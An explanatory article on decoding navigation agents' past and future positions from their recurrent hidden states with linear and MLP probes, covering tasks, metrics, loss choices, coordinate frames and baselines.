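# Decoding past and future position from the internal state of navigation agents

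## Navigation agents, their memory, and what a probe is

A navigation agent is a program that steers a real or simulated robot through a space towards a goal. Some agents build a map as they go. Others have no map in their design and store information from the route in a hidden state, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers that a neural network updates at every step. These numbers have no assigned meanings, so researchers can't simply look up where the agent has been.

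To find out what an agent's memory contains, researchers freeze the agent's weights, record its hidden state at many moments, and train a small separate model, called a probe or decoder, on those recordings. The probe learns to predict a quantity the researchers already know, such as the agent's position fifty steps earlier or ten steps later. If it predicts accurately on routes outside its training data, the hidden state carries information about the route. It is harder to determine what that implies about how the agent finds its goal.

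### Why a navigator needs memory

Each step of a navigation agent runs through the same loop. The agent receives an observation, updates its memory and picks an action. The action moves the robot, and the robot's new position determines the next observation. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Navigator Remember?*, write the loop as

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, v_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

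Here $v_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action, $h_t$ is the memory, and $\pi$ is the policy, which gives each possible action a probability. In this formula, information about earlier steps can reach the policy only through $h_t$.

That matters because each observation shows only a small part of the world's state. The full state includes the layout of the whole building, while the robot gets one camera image, some depth readings and perhaps its own pose (position and heading). Engineers call such a task partially observable. *Remember Where You Walk* (Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example, in which a four-legged robot has 70 seconds to visit as many of a maze's 25 cells as it can. The walls of a passage look the same whether or not the robot has already been down it.

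In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) measured how much navigation can depend on memory. Their agents have no camera and sense only their own movement, but they still reach the goal in about 95% of trials in unfamiliar houses. When their memory is limited to the latest observation, the success rate drops to nearly zero.

### The point-goal task and its scores

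Those blind agents perform the point-goal task, which a working group set out as a standard in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The agent starts somewhere in a building and must reach given coordinates, say 5 m north and 2 m west of its starting point. This would be trivial in an empty field, but indoors the coordinates give only the direction and straight-line distance to the goal, not the positions of the walls in between.

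Most of this work happens in simulation. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) argue in *Habitat* that training a physical robot by trial and error is slow, dangerous and hard to repeat exactly. Their simulator, Habitat, loads 3D scans of real buildings and can render more than 10,000 images a second on one graphics processor. The simulated robot is a cylinder 0.2 m wide with four actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, and stop. It receives the goal once, at the start, and an idealised sensor gives its current position and heading relative to its starting pose. A robot that hits a wall may slide along it or stay put, so counting its forward actions does not give the distance it has travelled.

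The agent learns by reinforcement learning. It acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In the blind-agent study, the reward for an ordinary step is the reduction in walking distance to the goal minus 0.001. A forward step straight along the shortest path therefore earns 0.249, and a turn on the spot earns −0.001. A correct stop earns 2.5. Wijmans and colleagues trained the agent for around 2 billion steps in 411 scenes from the Gibson collection of scans and 72 from Matterport3D. No term in the reward concerns maps or past positions, so any information about the route in the hidden state is there either because it helped the agent earn reward or as a by-product.

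One of the two scores that describe the result is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent issues the stop action close enough to the goal. Passing near the goal without stopping does not count, because the agent might have got there by chance. The required distance varies. Anderson's group recommended twice the robot's body width, the blind-agent study uses 0.2 m, and *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) uses 0.36 m, so success rates from different papers are not exactly comparable.

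The other score, SPL (success weighted by path length), also charges for wasted distance. Episode $i$ earns

$$\text{score}_i = S_i \times \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest walkable path and $p_i$ the length of the path the agent took. SPL is the average of these scores over all episodes. Suppose four episodes each have a shortest path of 10 m. The agent succeeds in three of them after walking 10, 12.5 and 20 m, and in the fourth it stops in the wrong room. The episodes contribute 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The success rate is 75% and the SPL is 2.3/4, or 0.575.

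Agents that behave quite differently can have the same SPL. Anderson and colleagues point out that an agent scores 0.5 if it takes the shortest path in half its episodes and fails in the rest, or if it always arrives but walks twice the necessary distance. The score is also strict, because it compares an agent without a map to a path that only someone with a map could plan. In 2018 the working group expected 0.5 to be a good result in complex, unfamiliar buildings. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) trained agents with a depth camera and the position sensor for 2.5 billion steps. The agents failed about once in a thousand episodes and came within 3% of the shortest path.

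SPL is still the usual measure in 2026, though it fits some tasks badly. When the agent has to search for an object, SPL compares its path with the shortest route to the object, but the agent can't plan that route without knowing where the object is. *StopWatch* (2026) therefore adds a version that compares the agent with an expert explorer instead.

### The hidden state

Most of these agents use recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time, computing its new hidden state from the current input and the previous hidden state. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed after training, so they are the same in every building. The hidden state changes at every step and is specific to one episode.

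The two common designs are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both update memory by a rule that Magnus and colleagues summarise, following earlier work by Le and colleagues, as scaling each old entry and then adding something new:

$$m_t = F_t \odot m_{t-1} + U_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The network computes $F_t$ and $U_t afresh at each step. An entry of $F_t$ near 1 preserves the old value, and an entry near 0 erases it. A GRU keeps one vector, while an LSTM keeps two. The vector $c$ follows this rule, and $h$ is a filtered version of $c$ that feeds the rest of the network. For an LSTM, "hidden state" here means both vectors.

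The blind agents' LSTM has three layers, each with two 512-entry vectors, so its state holds 3 × 512 × 2 = 3,072 numbers. All of them are zero when an episode begins, so any information the state contains about a particular house must come from the current episode. General knowledge, such as what floor plans tend to look like, is stored in the weights. An episode can last 2,000 steps, and a full log of position and heading over that time would need 8,000 numbers. That log would not fit at one number per entry, so the network has to compress or discard some of it, and finding out which parts of the route remain in the state requires measurement.

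Some systems clear the vector more often. *Memory Over Maps* (2026) uses a ready-made DD-PPO navigator as part of a larger robot system and resets its LSTM whenever the goal changes, which erases any information the LSTM held about the route so far.

Learned memory can also grow during an episode instead of staying a fixed-size vector. *PoliFormer* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GRU agents do nearly perfectly at point-goal navigation but much less well when they must search for an object. It replaces the GRU with a transformer, a network that stores features from every earlier step and uses all of them at each new one. The computation per step therefore grows with the length of the episode, while a recurrent network's stays constant.

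### Written maps and unlabelled vectors

Many navigation systems from 2026 explicitly record where the robot has been, so no probe is needed to find out. In *SuperNav-1.5* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a large language model steers the robot. A mapping program draws an occupancy map, a floor plan that marks free space and obstacles, and the model attaches notes to it. Each note has a name, a description, a list of facts and a pose. The model finds notes by keyword, and a person could do the same. The stored memory is also kept for later visits, and on a second visit from a new starting point it raised SPL from 0.436 to 0.502. Peng and colleagues keep a list of the robot's past poses alongside a map with cells marked free, occupied or unknown, so a person can read the robot's position $k$ steps ago from the list.

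Explicit memory of this sort can lose information. *RAVEN* (2026) notes that maps with semantic labels are interpretable but lose whatever falls outside their fixed vocabulary of labels. A learned vector is not limited to such a vocabulary, and designers still choose it for real machines. In *RangeNav*, Foo, Patel and colleagues (2026) drive a four-legged robot through crowds and construction sites with a policy whose memory of the past is one recurrent state of 512 unlabeled numbers.

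Magnus and colleagues built an intermediate kind of memory, a grid of 50 × 50 cells laid over the maze, with three numbers per cell. The robot rewrites only the cells around its estimated position, so an outsider knows which place each number belongs to, but not what the number means. They compared this grid with an LSTM of 1,000 units and several other memories, and trained every agent together with an extra network that had to reconstruct the maze's walls. The agents all explored a similar share of the maze, between 65% and 83%. The reconstruction improved much as the robot walked only with the grid memory, where its error fell from 0.33 to 0.1.

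The LSTM agent explored well, but probes decoded the maze layout poorly from its internal state, even though training had encouraged it to retain the layout. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent's state vector contains a readable map, at least in mazes like these, where exploring did not require one.

### How a probe works

The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A thermometer should measure temperature without changing it, and training a probe likewise adjusts the probe's parameters and leaves the network unchanged.

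To probe a navigation agent, researchers first train it and freeze its weights. They then run it through many episodes and, at each step, save its hidden state alongside the true value of some quantity, which the simulator provides exactly. They fit the probe on some of these pairs and score it on pairs they held back. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the score depends on the choice of probe and the data used to fit it, as well as on the network.

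The blind agents, for example, have no touch sensor, so a collision shows up only as a forward action that moved the robot less than it should have. Detecting one requires the robot's position both before and after the action. Wijmans and colleagues trained a probe on a million recorded hidden states to tell whether the last action had ended in a collision, and it was right 98% of the time on held-out data. They compare this with 50% for random guessing, which is a weak baseline if collisions are rare, since always answering "no collision" would then also beat 50%. Using only 10 of the hidden state's 3,072 entries, the probe was still 96% accurate.

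That probe was linear. A linear model multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = W h + b$$

To predict a two-dimensional displacement from 3,072 entries, $W$ has 6,144 weights and $b$ has two numbers. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent collides, a further function turns the sum into a probability. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, stacks several such steps with a simple non-linear function between them, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets it compute things that no weighted sum can. Suppose two entries of a hidden state equal the agent's coordinates $x$ and $y$. A linear probe could read off either coordinate perfectly but could not compute the distance from the start, $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, which an MLP could approximate closely.

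The example also shows a problem with MLP probes. The probe computed the distance, which the vector did not explicitly contain. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a probe with enough capacity may learn the task itself instead of revealing structure that was already there. Researchers have not settled how complex a probe should be, so *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports linear and MLP results side by side. This seems sensible for position decoding because the gap between the two scores is informative.

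### What a good score leaves open

A high probe score can suggest three things that each need separate evidence: that the hidden state contains the information, that the information is in a simple form, and that the agent uses it.

Presence is the weakest of them. If the aim is only to find out whether the information is there, a powerful probe is the right tool, as Pimentel and colleagues argued in work that Belinkov reviews. But this is an easy test to pass. Processing can't add information about a route beyond what the observations contained, so a raw log of every observation would hold at least as much information as any hidden state. Even untrained networks preserve much of the information in their input. When Alain and Bengio put probes on a randomly initialised network for handwritten digits, its random features cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

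A linear probe tests the form in which a hidden state holds information. Alain and Bengio illustrate why form matters by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would alert a person in time to run. If a weighted sum of the hidden state's values can recover past position, the agent's next layer could recover it just as easily, because that layer also begins with weighted sums.

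How accurately a probe can decode information does not show whether the agent uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a hidden state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent the objects, yet those parts had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the same parts did influence the answer, although probes could read the count from them only weakly.

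In navigation, the evidence that agents use the information probes read is often only suggestive. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose controls an outside supervisor temporarily takes over. After such an interruption, probes recovered less about the task from the drone's hidden state, and the drone collided more often once it had control again. Redesigned networks kept more of the information readable, and the best of them cut these collisions by 74%. These results fit the idea that the drone relies on what the probes read, but they fit equally well with the interruption damaging several things at once, including the readable information. Distinguishing between these explanations requires changing the hidden state directly and observing what the agent does.

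## How a displacement decoder is built, trained and scored

A displacement decoder takes an agent's hidden state at one moment and predicts where the agent was, or will be, a fixed number of steps earlier or later. Wijmans and colleagues used small neural networks as decoders for their blind agents. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used linear regression for agents that forage for food and water in a 96 × 96 grid world. The two methods start the same way but differ in the model, the loss and the score, and each of these choices affects what a good or bad result means.

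### From recorded episodes to training pairs

As with any probe, the raw material is a recording of the frozen agent, here its hidden state $h_t$ and true position $s_t$ at every step $t$. The researchers choose a horizon $k$ and pair each hidden state with the displacement

$$d_{t,k} = s_{t+k} - s_t$$

When $k=-50$, this vector points from the agent's present position to its position 50 steps ago, and when $k=10$, to its position 10 steps from now.

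Wijmans and colleagues collect every possible pair from each episode. An episode with 300 recorded steps yields 290 pairs at $k=10$ but only 50 at $k=250$, and an episode with 200 steps yields none at $k=250$. The long-horizon pairs therefore come only from long episodes, which tend to be those with distant goals or wrong turns. As a result, a graph of error against $k$ is based on somewhat different episodes at small and large $k$.

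Each horizon has its own decoder, $f_k$. The decoder for 50 steps ago is independent of the one for 51 steps ago, so a sequence of decoded points may not form a path that a robot could follow.

To recover a position, the researchers add the predicted displacement to the known current position:

$$\hat{s}_{t+k} = s_t + f_k(h_t)$$

Training the decoder to output $s_{t+k}$ directly would make its score hard to interpret. Suppose a blind agent is 20 m from its start. Its sensor supplies its current position at every step, and ten steps can move it at most 2.5 m. A decoder that copied the current position out of the hidden state would be off by at most 2.5 m, or 12.5% of the distance from the start, without any information about those ten steps. When the target is displacement, copying the current position is equivalent to predicting zero movement.

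People who forecast the paths of pedestrians and vehicles also predict displacements. The neural network in *Road User Position Prediction in Urban Environments via Locally Weighted Learning* (2022) takes a road user's position, speed and orientation, outputs a displacement, and adds it to the current position. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues report in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019) that predicting displacements gives smaller errors than predicting absolute positions.

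They also found that a network given absolute coordinates can learn which way people tend to walk in a particular range of coordinates, and then predict poorly in a new scene. They trained on four scenes and tested on a fifth. When the fifth was a hotel entrance, where most paths ran at right angles to those in the training scenes, a plain feed-forward network had an average error of 1.59 m, compared with 0.27 m from assuming that everyone keeps walking straight.

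An agent's current position still helps predict its displacement. An agent 20 m east of its start was probably further west 50 steps ago, so its position alone gives a fair guess at the direction of its past displacement. The observation-only control measures how accurate such guesses are.

### Ridge regression and the multilayer perceptron

The foraging agents have a GRU with 512 units. For each horizon, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fit a linear decoder,

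$$f(h) = A h + b, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{2 \times 512}, \quad b \in \mathbb{R}^2$$

which has 1,026 adjustable numbers. They choose $A$ and $b$ by ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert d_i - (A h_i + b) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert^2$$

Here $i$ runs over the $N$ training pairs, $\lVert A \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary least squares.

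The penalty is there because some of the GRU's units stay inactive for entire episodes. If a unit is zero in every training example, its weight has no effect on the predictions, so the data can't determine it and the penalty sets it to zero. When two units always have the same value, the data determine only the sum of their weights. Weights of 1,000 and −999 give the same predictions as 0.5 and 0.5, but would produce large errors if the two units differed slightly on new data. The penalty depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is almost two million for the large pair and 0.5 for the small pair, so even a weak penalty is enough to select the small pair.

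Ridge regression has an exact solution. If the rows of $H$ are the hidden states and the rows of $Y$ the displacements, both with their averages subtracted, then

$$A = Y^\top H \,(H^\top H + \alpha I)^{-1}$$

The decoder does not require iterative training, and the researchers can inspect its weights to see which units contribute to decoding each horizon.

Wijmans and colleagues' decoder is an MLP with three layers:

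$$z_1 = \sigma(\mathcal{N}(W_1 h + b_1)), \quad z_2 = \sigma(\mathcal{N}(W_2 z_1 + b_2)), \quad f(h) = W_3 z_2 + b_3$$

The vector $z_1$ has 256 entries and $z_2$ has 128. $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. $\mathcal{N}$ is batch normalisation, which rescales each entry using its average and spread over a batch of examples to make training steadier. The output has three numbers, the third of which is the change in height.

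With 3,072 inputs, this decoder has about 820,000 weights and offsets, roughly 800 times as many as the ridge decoder. Its weights can't be solved for exactly, so an algorithm called AdamW adjusts them in small steps, using 256 pairs at a time. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which works much like the ridge penalty.

### The loss, and when to stop

Training adjusts the decoder to minimize a number called the loss, which is usually the squared error. *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space* (2019) used squared error to train MLPs that decode an agent's current coordinates and heading. If headings are expressed in degrees, the squared error between 359° and 1° is large, even though the two headings differ by only 2°. Predicting the heading's cosine and sine instead of the angle avoids this problem.

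Squared error gives a great deal of weight to rare large misses. A 6 m error counts 144 times as much as one of 0.5 m. In navigation such misses are common enough to matter, because an agent sometimes doubles back and ends up far from where its recent motion suggested. Wijmans and colleagues use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For an error $e$ in one coordinate and a threshold $\delta$,

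$$L_\delta(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le \delta \\ \delta\,(|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 1 m, the 6 m error counts 44 times as much as the 0.5 m one. The slope of the loss is constant beyond the threshold, so a 6 m error changes the decoder's weights no more strongly than a 2 m error does.

An MLP with 820,000 weights can also memorise peculiarities of its training pairs, in which case training error keeps falling while error on other data starts to rise. To prevent this, the researchers use early stopping. They check the decoder at intervals on a validation set, data that they don't use to adjust the weights, and end training when the error on it stops falling. Because they use the validation set to choose the stopping point, the error on it is slightly too low, and the final score should come from a third set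 of data.

### What the coordinate frame does to a linear decoder

The coordinates of a displacement depend on the choice of axes, although its length is the same in every frame. Vickerstaff and Cheung (2012) set out the options in *Which coordinate system for modelling path integration?*, a review of how animals keep track of the way home. Their geocentric frame, one kind of allocentric frame, has its origin at the start of the journey and axes that point in fixed directions on the ground. Their egocentric frame has its origin in the animal's body, with one axis pointing forward and the other to the left. The heading $\phi$ is the anticlockwise angle from the fixed $x$ axis to the forward direction.

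Suppose the displacement is $(\Delta x, \Delta y)$ in the allocentric frame. Rotating it by $-\phi$ gives the egocentric version:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{forward} &= \Delta x \cos\phi + \Delta y \sin\phi \\ \text{left} &= -\Delta x \sin\phi + \Delta y \cos\phi \end{aligned}$$

Every term on the right is a product of a displacement and a function of heading. A linear decoder computes a sum of the hidden state's entries with fixed weights, so it cannot multiply one entry by another. If the hidden state contains $\Delta x$, $\Delta y$, $\cos\phi$ and $\sin\phi$ as separate entries, a linear decoder can recover the allocentric displacement and the heading perfectly but still fail to recover the egocentric displacement, even though those four numbers determine it.

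Four equally common cases show how badly it can fail. The agent faces east (0°) or west (180°), and the place to decode is 1 m to the east or west.

| Heading | $\cos\phi$ | $\Delta x$ | Forward displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 1 | 1 m | 1 m |
| East | 1 | −1 m | −1 m |
| West | −1 | 1 m | −1 m |
| West | −1 | −1 m | 1 m |

A linear decoder predicts a weighted sum of $\cos\phi$ and $\Delta x$, plus a constant. The inputs cancel across the two cases where the place is in front of the agent, and also across the two where it is behind, so the decoder's predictions have the same total for both pairs. The true totals are 2 m and −2 m, so the best a linear decoder can do is predict zero every time. An MLP can get all four cases right by computing $|\cos\phi + \Delta x| - 1$, and two ReLU units are enough to compute the absolute value.

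A linear decoder does better on real agents than in this table because real agents mostly walk the way they are facing. Their egocentric displacement over the next few steps is usually some distance straight ahead, and the constant $b$ alone captures much of that. This pattern weakens over longer horizons, as the agent turns more.

Conversely, if a network stored displacements egocentrically, along with its heading, a linear decoder would succeed in the egocentric frame and could fail in the allocentric one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues train decoders for both frames to find out which one the agent uses. A linear comparison shows only which version is available as a weighted sum. Fitting an MLP as well would be necessary to tell whether the information for the other version is missing or just requires a multiplication.

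There is a reason to expect the allocentric version in an agent that remembers many places. A past position in fixed coordinates never changes, so the network can store it once, and a linear decoder can subtract the current position from it to get the displacement. In egocentric coordinates every turn moves every remembered place. The equations in *Egocentric Path Integration Models and their Application to Desert Arthropods* show the work involved for a single place, the animal's home. If home lies at distance $r$ and angle $\delta$ from the body axis, and the animal turns by $\omega$ and then walks a distance $s$, home's new coordinates are

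$$X' = r\cos(\delta - \omega) - s, \qquad Y' = r\sin(\delta - \omega)$$

If an agent turns 10° to the left without walking, the coordinates of a place 10 m straight behind it change from (−10, 0) to about (−9.85, 1.74). Vickerstaff and Cheung conclude that fixed Cartesian coordinates look like the most robust choice for animals. They also give equations for converting between the frames they discuss, and warn that behaviour alone will hardly reveal which frame an animal uses.

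### Two doors and the wall between them

Suppose an agent is walking down a room towards two doors, both 4 m ahead, one 3 m to the left and the other 3 m to the right. From the same hidden state, it takes the left door half the time and the right door half the time. A decoder trained with squared error will predict the average of the two positions, which is a point 4 m straight ahead, in the wall between the doors.

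The reason is general. Let $m$ be the average of the displacements that follow a given hidden state. For any prediction $\hat{d}$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert d - \hat{d} \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert d - m \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{d} - m \rVert^2$$

The first part doesn't depend on the prediction, and the second is smallest when $\hat{d} = m$. So the best prediction is the average outcome, even if that outcome never happens. In the example, predicting the wall is wrong by 3 m every time, for a mean squared error of 9 m². Predicting the left door is right half the time and wrong by 6 m otherwise, for a mean squared error of 18 m². In *Mixture density networks*, Bishop (1994) made the general point about neural networks that the average of several correct answers need not be correct.

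The Huber loss changes this only partly. With a threshold of 1 m and even odds, every prediction from 2 m left of centre to 2 m right of it gives the same loss, which is lower than the loss at either door. If the agent takes the left door 60% of the time, the best prediction under squared error is 0.6 m left of centre, still deep in the wall, while under the Huber loss it is about 2.3 m left, close to the more likely door.

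Averaging over different directions shortens the predicted future displacement. If an agent is equally likely to end up 4 m to the north, south, east or west, the best squared-error prediction is that it doesn't move. A short predicted displacement can therefore mean either that the agent will stay nearby or that the decoder can't determine which way it will go. The decoder may be unable to determine this because the agent has not yet chosen a door, or because the hidden state encodes the choice in a form the decoder can't read.

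Unlike its future, the agent's past is already fixed, but several routes can lead to the same hidden state if the network has discarded what distinguished them. The decoder will then average over those routes.

### Decoders that output probabilities

Bishop's remedy was to predict the whole distribution of outcomes, as a mixture of several bell curves whose positions and widths the network supplies. Position decoders more often divide the floor into cells and treat the task as classification. In the simplest version each cell $j$ has a weight vector $w_j$ and an offset $b_j$, and

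$$P(j \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}{\sum_m \exp(w_m \cdot h + b_m)}$$

Training minimises $-\log P(j \mid h)$, where $j$ is the true cell. In the two-door example, the decoder would assign a probability of one half to each door and zero to the wall.

*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) used a linear classifier of this kind over the cells of a maze. It also tracked the entropy of the predicted distribution, a measure of uncertainty that a point prediction doesn't provide. Entropy is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. Two equally likely cells give 1 bit, and a hundred give about 6.6 bits.

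The cells have drawbacks, though. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) divided London into 50 × 50 squares, each 100 m wide, so a decoder that picked the right square and reported its centre could still be off by up to 71 m. The loss also ignores distance, so it penalizes probability placed on the next square as much as probability placed across the city. Finally, a decoder learns the weights for a square from visits to that square, which suits an agent that stays in one city or maze but makes little sense when every episode takes place in a different house. A grid of displacements centred on the agent would avoid this last problem.

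Some decoders predict what each location contains instead of producing one distribution over places. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model that moves around a grid. Its probe predicts how likely each cell is to hold the agent, the goal, a wall and so on, and the agent's decoded location is the cell with the highest probability of "agent". Because the probe classifies each cell separately, it can label two cells as the agent, or none.

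Wijmans and colleagues trained a similar decoder to mark every place a blind agent had visited. They did this to produce clearer pictures, and they note that the decoder is unsuitable for questions about time, because a map of visited places does not show when the agent was in each one.

### Absolute and relative error

The absolute error of one prediction is the distance between the predicted and the true position, $\lVert \hat{d} - d \rVert$. It is the same in the allocentric and egocentric frames, since rotating both vectors doesn't change the distance between them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the mean of the squared errors. RMSE gives more weight to large errors than the mean error does. For example, errors of 0, 0 and 3 m have a mean of 1 m and an RMSE of 1.73 m.

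Errors in metres grow with the horizon almost automatically, because the agent has had more time to move. In Schöller and colleagues' tests, the straight-line forecast was off by 0.39 m on average over the next 12 time steps but by 0.83 m at the last of them. Relative error is an attempt to correct for this. It divides each error by the distance the agent actually moved:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{d} - d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

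If a decoder predicts no movement, then $\hat{d} = 0$ and the relative error is 1 for every pair at every horizon, so 1 is a natural reference line. But averaging these ratios can give strange results, as three predictions that are each wrong by 1 m show.

| True displacement | Decoder's error | Decoder's relative error | Error of "no movement" | Relative error of "no movement" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
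| 4 m | 1 m | 0.25 | 4 m | 1 |
| 3 m | 1 m | 0.33 | 3 m | 1 |
| 0.25 m | 1 m | 4 | 0.25 m | 1 |
| **Mean** | **1 m** | **1.53** | **2.42 m** | **1** |

The decoder has a mean relative error of 1.53, which is worse than predicting that the agent stands still. However, its mean absolute error is less than half that of the stand-still prediction. The decoder also does better when its mean error is divided by the mean displacement, which gives 1/2.42, or 0.41.

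The whole disagreement comes from the 0.25 m displacement, where a 1 m error counts sixteen times as much as it does at 4 m. Displacements this small arise whenever an agent walks some distance and returns close to where it started. The mean relative error is therefore very sensitive to how a decoder handles backtracking, while a ratio of means is barely affected. When the agent has only turned on the spot, the true displacement is zero and the relative error is undefined. This happens often at short horizons, since a half turn takes 18 steps of 10°. Anyone who computes the score has to leave those pairs out or set a minimum for the denominator.

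All of these scores are correct, but any one of them alone can leave out a lot. The median relative error in the example is 0.33, and it would still be 0.33 if the third prediction's error were ten times larger. It seems best to report both absolute and relative error, and to state how the errors are averaged.

### Simple baselines

An error of 1 m means little without the error of a much simpler method on the same pairs for comparison. The simplest method is to predict no movement, which uses no information about the agent. A decoder with a larger absolute error than this has learned nothing useful at that horizon.

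The constant-velocity baseline assumes that the agent keeps doing what it did in the last step:

$$\hat{d}_{t,k} = k\,(s_t - s_{t-1})$$

With a negative $k$, the same formula extends the last step into the past. *Road User Position Prediction in Urban Environments via Locally Weighted Learning* writes the forecast as speed times orientation times elapsed time. Over five outdoor pedestrian scenes, Schöller and colleagues measured an average error of 0.39 m for this constant-velocity forecast, against 0.44 m and 0.45 m for two specialised neural networks that also made a single prediction per person.

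The constant-velocity formula needs adjusting for indoor agents that must stop walking to turn. Suppose an agent has just stepped 0.25 m east. In the next 16 steps it walks 1 m further east, makes nine left turns of 10°, and walks 0.75 m north. Its true displacement is 1.25 m, so a prediction of no movement would be off by 1.25 m. The formula predicts 4 m due east, which is off by 3.1 m. If the last action had been a turn, the formula would have predicted no movement. A fairer version keeps the direction but uses a typical speed. Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents cover about 89 m in 1,000 steps, or 0.09 m per step. At that speed, the prediction is 1.4 m east, which is off by 0.86 m.

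The constant-velocity baseline matters most for claims about planning. An agent's current motion partly predicts its near-future position, and a decoder can extract that motion from the hidden state. A decoder of future position that only matches this baseline therefore provides no evidence that the hidden state contains information about where the agent intends to go.

The average-displacement baseline always predicts the mean displacement of the training pairs at that horizon. A ridge decoder approaches this baseline as its penalty grows, because $A$ shrinks toward zero and leaves only $b$. In an allocentric frame, the displacements of agents that set off in all directions nearly cancel out, so the baseline predicts almost no movement. The baseline is harder to beat in an egocentric frame, because the average future displacement points forward. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take their chance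 level from the average displacement per time step.

Wijmans and colleagues use a shuffled-state baseline. They train a second set of decoders with the same architecture, loss and training procedure as the first, but pair each displacement with a hidden state picked at random from a different trajectory. The state must come from a different trajectory because one from a few steps earlier on the same route would still contain much of the right information. With the link between state and displacement broken, the most a decoder can learn is a single prediction for the whole data set, which for squared error is the average displacement. Any gap between the scores of the real and shuffled decoders therefore comes from the pairing of hidden states with routes.

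That gap shows only that the hidden state contains some information about this particular route. A hidden state that held only the agent's current position and heading, copied from its sensors, could also beat a shuffled one, and so could the hidden state of an untrained network. The observation-only and untrained-network controls test for these two possibilities.

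## Maze agents: linear decoders against deeper ones

Researchers were decoding the positions of maze agents well before the work on blind agents. A DeepMind team trained agents for *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* to find goals in simulated 3D mazes from a first-person camera. Each maze has a fixed layout. The goal stays in one place in some mazes and moves at the start of every episode in others. When the agent reaches the goal, it reappears elsewhere in the maze and has to get back, as many times as it can before the episode ends.

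The team's linear classifier predicts the agent's position as one of 50 cells in a small maze, 135 in a large one and 77 in the I-maze, which is shaped like the letter I. Its input is the 256-entry $h$ vector of the agent's last LSTM, so the I-maze decoder has just under 20,000 parameters. The entropy of its prediction jumps when the agent reappears in a new place, because a single view can match several corridors. The entropy falls again as the agent moves and sees more, until nearly all the probability is on the correct cell.

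That pattern suggests a state that accumulates evidence, but a single image already reveals a lot about position in a maze that never changes. In the small maze with a fixed goal, a decoder correctly located an agent with no memory 64.3% of the time. The agent's weights could have stored which view belongs to which place.

In the small maze with a moving goal, decoding was 51.8% accurate for the agent without memory and 51.1% for a plain LSTM agent, so recurrence alone didn't help. Accuracy was 85.5% for an agent that had two LSTMs, received its own velocity, last action and last reward, and had to predict depth during training. That agent scored 91 points per episode, against 64 and 66 for the other two. The team observed that decoding accuracy and reward seem to go together.

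### The I-maze exception

In the I-maze, the agent starts in the central corridor, and the goal is hidden in an alcove in one of the four arms. The position decoder was 87.8% accurate for the plain LSTM agent but only 68.5% for an agent with two LSTMs that had also learned to predict depth and detect when it had returned to an earlier place.

The agent with the lower decoding accuracy navigated better. Over 100 test episodes it averaged 252 points, against 203 for the plain LSTM agent. It took 10.7 seconds to first find the goal and 2.7 seconds on average to return to it, compared with 15.3 and 3.2 seconds for the plain LSTM agent. Two other agents with two LSTMs had even lower decoding accuracies, 62.3% and 61.0%, and scored 269 and 251.

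The team attributes this to the maze's symmetry. Opposite branches look almost identical, and the same actions lead to diagonally opposite arms. For example, going straight and then turning left twice reaches either the top-left or the bottom-right arm, depending on which end the agent starts from. An agent may therefore need only two routines to perform well, and little information about its exact position. To check this, the team projected the LSTM's cell activations onto a plane. The plain agent's activations formed four clusters, one for each goal arm. Those of the agent with two LSTMs formed two main clusters, each combining a pair of diagonally opposite arms.

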